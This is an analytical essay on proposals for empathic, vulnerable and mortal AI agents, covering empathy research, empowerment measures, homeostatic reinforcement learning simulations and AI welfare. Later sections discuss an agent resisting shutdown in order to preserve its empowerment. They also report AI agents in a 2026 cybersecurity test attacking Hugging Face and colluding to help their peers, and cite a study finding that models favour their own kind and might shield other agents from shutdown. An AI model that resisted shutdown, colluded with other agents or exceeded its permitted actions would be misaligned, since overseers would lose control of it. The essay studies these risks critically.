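The two positions are compatible if the 2014 claim is about brains, where the systems overlap, and the 2023 claim is about machines, where engineers can build one capacity without the other. The word "cleanly" also allows for some separation in people. But by 2020, Christov-Moore was arguing that shared feelings inform people's judgements about what others think. If machines also needed affect to understand people, a machine without it would tend to misread them and be too clumsy to manipulate them as a sociopath does. To fear a skilled manipulator, he has to accept that a machine can understand people well without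 sharing any of their feelings.

### Would empathy make a machine fair?

Even a machine that did share people's feelings might treat them badly. Bloom argues that empathy is biased, because people feel more of it for those who are attractive or share their ethnic or national background. It is also insensitive to numbers, since one named child moves people more than a hundred anonymous ones, although a hundred deaths are plainly worse. A robot allocating medicine after an earthquake shouldn't have either flaw.

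Performative empathy may be better here. The commentary *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) describes tests in which ChatGPT, unlike people, neither tended to avoid expressing empathy for strangers nor grew tired and reluctant over time. These tests covered only what the chatbot wrote, not how it would share anything of value, but they suggest that some familiar faults of empathy come from the part of empathy that Christov-Moore and colleagues want to add to AI. Tiredness certainly looks like a fault that a creature with limited energy would have and a chatbot would not.

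Affect can also get in the way of helping. Bloom describes an elderly relative with cancer who did best with doctors who stayed calm when he was anxious. A robot nurse that recoiled from the pain of an injection would be useless. Christov-Moore's own study of moral dilemmas, if its data are sound, suggests that resonance can make people less willing to cause harm that would save lives.

Bloom's alternative is compassion, by which he means concern for someone without mirroring their distress. He cites brain scans of Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former scientist. When Ricard meditated on compassion, the scans didn't show the activity usually seen when non-meditators think about others' pain. When he tried to share the pain instead, that activity appeared, and he soon felt burned out. The neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues then trained other people in either empathy or compassion.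 Empathy training made people feel worse, even about everyday situations, while compassion training increased positive emotions and altruism.

If these results are right, resonance isn't needed for kindness, at least in adults who already care about others. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that the trainees had a lifetime of feelings and attachments to build on. A machine has none, so someone has to explain why it would care about others at all.

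They could also answer the objection that empathy is biased. People can learn to extend their empathy, and engineers might design a machine's top-down control to ignore nationality or looks. But then the fairness would come from that control and its designers, so empathy would be only one part of what makes the machine safe.

### Could a vulnerable machine be wronged?

If a machine can be harmed, people might also be able to wrong it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050 because a conscious machine might suffer, according to *Artificial consciousness*. Metzinger and others have also considered whether a machine could be conscious without suffering, perhaps in something like the states Buddhist meditators describe. That would be kinder to the machine, but it fits poorly with the 2023 proposal if serenity makes the machine indifferent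 to its own damage.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) show how attempts to make AI safe could be cruel. They imagine Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain. Her makers erase her memory, trick her into thinking she has escaped so they can see what she does, and repeatedly make her feel stress or fear alongside unwanted thoughts until she stops having those thoughts.

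Making bad thoughts unpleasant is uncomfortably similar to making bad actions upset a machine's internal balance, although Emma is far more humanlike than a robot with a variable for its "health". Bradley and Saad's argument applies only to systems that merit moral consideration. They think developers of such systems should delay until they have resolved the ethical problems.

Christov-Moore and colleagues could say that their machines need only behave as if they were hurt, which Damasio's wording allows. If the machines feel nothing, nobody wrongs them. But then the machines seem to be in the same position as the chatbots, which also feel nothing while acting as though they care.

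The best reply is probably that the behaviour has a different cause. A chatbot loses nothing when the person it is consoling comes to harm, whereas a vulnerable agent's own condition could get worse when another's does. Researchers can test whether this makes an agent help in situations its designers never planned for, without deciding whether the agent feels anything. Christov-Moore and a partly different group of co-authors set out the mathematics for such agents in the 2025 paper on embodiment, which also circulated that year as *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*.

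## The 2025–2026 paper on vulnerable, mortal agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to act in an environment where it receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward.

Designers usually decide what an agent is rewarded for. Christov-Moore and colleagues instead ask what an agent would do if its basic task were to keep itself in working order, and whether it would start to look after others. Christov-Moore and Arthur Juliani, who also works at the Santa Monica institute, contributed equally to the paper. The 2023 essay claimed that only a vulnerable machine could be fully empathic, and the new paper tries to explain how vulnerability could lead to care.

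### From damage to care

In most simulations, the agent's program is outside the world it acts in, so events there can't damage it. A video-game character can lose a leg while the software controlling it works as well as ever. Christov-Moore and colleagues want agents whose sensors, moving parts and policy all belong to the environment, so that events can change them. They call this condition "being-in-the-world", after the philosopher Martin Heidegger. It can help an agent as well as harm it. A young child's surroundings can do it lasting harm, but the same openness to change lets it learn what it will need as an adult.

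Their other condition, "being-towards-death", is that the agent drifts towards terminal states unless it acts to prevent this. A terminal state is one that the agent can't leave. Endings in reinforcement learning are usually followed by a fresh start, as when a chess program loses and begins another game, but a mortal agent doesn't get one. It also has to spend energy just to stay as it is, because bodies wear out.

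Many losses short of death are also hard to undo. The group gives the example of a glass jar. Anyone can put the lid back on, but restoring the jar after it is smashed would take a great deal of time and energy.

An agent has *integrity* as long as it can still avoid terminal states, and its *health* is the likelihood that it will keep its integrity over some period. A forecast of better or worse health gives the agent something like a good or bad feeling. If the forecast is bad and the agent can't fix the problem at once, the result is *stress*, a signal that its policy or its model of the world needs revising.

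Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong in an open-ended world. On this account, the best general preparation is to keep many options open, and doing that for long requires an accurate understanding of cause and effect. The group expects this understanding to carry over to new situations better than habits learned for one task.

Other agents matter because they can add to those options or take them away. They can share information and resources, so an agent that plans far enough ahead has reason to keep the others able to act.

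The group also argues that the boundary of the self can move. An agent controls its own body imperfectly, and it learns what belongs to that body partly by finding out what it can predict and coordinate with. If a partner is reliable enough, the agent may come to model the partner as an extension of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues compare this to the way social animals quickly identify with others who mimic them or move in time with them.

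Both arguments are weakest where people most need care. The paper's opening example is eldercare, but a frail man with dementia can't repair a robot or tell it anything useful, and he may be unreliable and hard to coordinate with. The group accepts that an agent can sometimes gain power by forcing another to serve it, but replies that this often backfires in the long run because it destroys the benefits of cooperation, at least where the parties depend on each other enough. That condition isn't met here, because the robot hardly depends on the man, even though he depends on it.

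### Measuring options in bits

The group's measure of options is empowerment, which Daniel Polani, another of the paper's authors, introduced with two colleagues in 2005. In its standard form, the empowerment of an agent in state *s* is:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*), taking the maximum over all ways of choosing actions

Here *A* is the agent's action, *S′* is the resulting state, and *I* is their mutual information, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. Because the formula takes the maximum, empowerment measures what an agent could bring about, whatever it chooses to do.

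To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose a robot has four possible moves and each reliably takes it to a different room. Four distinguishable outcomes give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a fall damages the robot so that it can reach only two rooms, it has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A dead robot stays where it is whatever the command, so it has one outcome and log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A robot that still rolls around but does not respond to commands also has 0 bits, because its commands don't affect where it ends up.

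A technician who can repair the damage in an hour makes no difference to the robot's empowerment over the next minute, but over a day, keeping the technician able to work is worth up to one bit. The argument therefore needs long horizons. The resulting care is also conditional, since a visitor who can't repair anything is worth nothing to the robot by this measure.

### What changed between versions

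*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* came out on 8 October 2025 with nine authors and was revised three days later. The third version has a new title, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, and a tenth author, Joel Lehman of Oxford.

The emphasis has moved towards practical robots. The new abstract begins with eldercare, disaster response and space missions. In the title, "generalization", which means coping with conditions unlike those in training, has replaced "open-endedness". The October abstract drew on Nietzsche's "will-to-power" to explain why agents would maximise their control over the future. The new abstract omits Nietzsche and has more on how the self might expand to include others.

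"Enable" is somewhat stronger than "allow for", but the paper is still a proposal for research. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and the funding statement in the third version is still the template's placeholder, "List funding sources here".

### Simulations of helping

Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulations in which damage blurs an agent's sensors, wear weakens its motors, or low energy limits how much it can compute. The closest existing tests come from Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University and Kingson Man, who proposed homeostatic machines with Damasio in 2019 and co-wrote the 2023 essay.

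*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) adapts an experiment on capuchin monkeys in which one monkey has food and can share it through a mesh. In the paper's version, a "possessor" agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a "partner" that has none. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. A run ends early if either agent stays low for ten steps.

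The possessor has a "drive", a number that grows as its energy moves away from the desired level, and it earns reward by reducing this number. Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor:

- One knew and cared only about its own energy.
- One could also observe the partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy.
- One could not observe the partner, but the partner's drive counted towards its own, which they call affective empathy.
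- One had both.

For the last two, the possessor's total drive was *D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner).

Only the possessors with this coupling learned to keep both agents alive. Those that could only observe the partner's hunger let it starve, much as those with no information did. Possessors that had only the coupling passed food very often because they couldn't observe when the partner needed it, while those with both kinds of empathy were better at passing it when the partner was hungry.

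The same pattern appeared in two more complicated worlds. In one, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and very low energy or a bad accident could leave either one unable to move until the other brought food.

In these experiments, the simulation simply told the possessor how the partner was doing. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, made this harder. Each agent's energy level now produced an outward "expression", a list of five numbers. The possessor learned to work back from its own expressions to its own energy, and then used the same decoder on the partner's expressions. They tested this in the food-sharing world and on the row of squares, where both agents survived for the following average numbers of steps:

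| Possessor | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupled to the partner | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

(The ranges cover two ways of presenting the partner's expression to the possessor.)

An agent in the top row loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies at −1, so a partner that started at the ideal level of 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps. Observing the partner therefore seems to have hardly helped it.

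Yoshida and Man were surprised that even an untrained decoder succeeded, and they can't fully explain why. The trained decoder is a neat small model of resonance, since the possessor interprets the partner's expressions using what it has learned about itself. But it works because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way, so a robot that learned how its own low battery looks from outside would not learn much about human faces.

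These results support the 2023 claim that cognitive empathy alone doesn't make an agent kind. They give much less support to the idea that care grows out of self-maintenance, because Yoshida and Man built the care in. The 0.5 in the formula makes the partner's trouble count half as much as the agent's own, and the agents learned how to act on that weighting.

An engineer could give the same instruction to a machine that nothing can damage. Self-maintenance is still useful here, because a possessor that cared only about the partner would give away all its food and soon starve, leaving it unable to help. This gives a vulnerable helper a reason to look after itself, but it doesn't explain why it would help.

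Yoshida and Man conclude that agents need a motive beyond their own homeostasis. Christov-Moore and colleagues nevertheless cite this work to support the idea that agents learn to care through increasingly accurate models of themselves and others. In the observing condition, agents had roughly that kind of accurate information about their partner, and they did not learn to care.

The simulations don't refute the paper either. In the food-sharing world, the partner can never return a favour, so a selfish possessor has nothing to gain from helping. The field is a fairer test because each agent might one day need rescuing, and self-interest still didn't produce helping there. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and training discounted a reward 1,000 steps away to less than 0.01% of the value of an immediate one, so the agents were far too short-sighted for the paper's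 argument to apply. They also started afresh after every death, and none maximised empowerment. A proper test would measure whether mortal agents with a long horizon and no coupling help each other.

### Would such a machine let people switch it off?

An agent that works to keep itself going has a reason to resist shutdown, and the paper's definitions strengthen that reason. A machine that is off can't affect anything, so it has 0 bits of empowerment, the lowest possible score. The prospect of a restart may not reduce the agent's resistance, because the group defines terminal states from the agent's own perspective, so a state can be terminal even if someone else could restore the agent's parts.

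Christov-Moore and colleagues' theory is reassuring in that the agent's future depends on people's futures. A robot that relies on humans for electricity and spare parts would harm itself by fighting them. This is a fair point, but the dependence protects people only as long as the robot needs them, and the group wants machines that are good at maintaining themselves. A robot could also need people without obeying them. It could work hard to keep its technicians safe and still hide from the one who has come to turn it off for good.

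Homeostasis without empowerment might be safer. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that homeostatic approaches benefit both alignment and safety. One attraction is that a homeostatic goal has a target. On Yoshida and Man's row of squares, too much energy counts against an agent as much as too little, so a well-fed agent has no reason to hoard food. Empowerment has no target, so an agent always does better with 3 bits than with 2. Christov-Moore and colleagues lose much of what makes homeostasis attractive by moving from self-maintenance to maximum empowerment.

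They also suggest that robust alignment "might only emerge from something that experiences these conditions of embodiment". Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives reasons to doubt this. He thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, and that this depends most on the motives that lead it to reject opportunities to go rogue. He argues that these motives needn't resemble human ones, just as image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make.

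Carlsmith also observes that humans generally resist death and brainwashing, the human counterparts of shutting down an AI and modifying its values. So a machine with a very human attitude to its own survival could be harder to correct than a less human-like one without that attitude.

Christov-Moore and colleagues disagree most sharply with Carlsmith over long time horizons. They hold that other people matter to the agent because it plans far ahead. Carlsmith mostly wants to avoid AI that pursues long-term outcomes of its own, because even slightly wrong goals could lead to disaster if a very capable system pursued them hard enough.

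But Carlsmith thinks alien motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on them in machines smarter than people. This favours the paper's proposal, since people might find it easier to understand a machine that faces some of the same constraints as they do. Even so, Carlsmith's approach seems better for shutdown, because it deals directly with the behaviour people want. In the paper's proposal, that behaviour would have to follow from the machine's need for others.

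Care between machines could even interfere with human control. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five language models in seven settings where they worked with or on other models. Some comforted a model that had received abusive comments, and some gave up their place in a queue for computing time so that another could work. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family. Cassel and colleagues warn that if an agent sees shutdown as harmful, it might try to shield other agents from it.

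They stress that they measured only behaviour that looks like concern. So the study doesn't refute Christov-Moore's view that current AI has no motive of its own to protect others, though it shows that models can act considerately without bodies to protect.

A recent incident makes the idea of an expanding self look riskier. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation which found that agents joined in out of "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some sacrificed their own scores to test techniques for the others. They raise the possibility that the agents treated the whole swarm as their self. If an agent's self expands to include those it can reliably coordinate with, it may be most likely to include copies of the agent, which are much easier to coordinate with than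 people.

### Is AI still confined to short tasks?

Christov-Moore and colleagues base their proposal partly on the limits of existing AI. They write that it generalises poorly, which has confined it to tasks that are fairly short or in which conditions change little. They also predict that agents able to work on their own for hours or days will probably need to be more sensitive to their environment, and so more vulnerable.

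The claim about short tasks is out of date for software. The research organisation METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed this length doubling every four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. These results don't test the prediction exactly, because a time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can run unattended. But they cast some doubt on it, because the models improved without bodies that could be damaged. Cassel and colleagues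 also mention a long task in which dozens of Claude agents worked together on their own to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

Results differ on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

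This looks more like the weakness Christov-Moore and colleagues describe, but it has a simpler explanation than a lack of vulnerability. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. A machine that monitored its own health would always have something to learn from, but it couldn't use its health to judge whether an argument was good.

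METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, whereas the paper is mainly about robots in places like care homes and disaster zones. A robot that drops a patient can't undo the mistake and try again, as a program often can after an error in its code, so METR's time horizons are weak evidence of how long a robot could work safely under those conditions.
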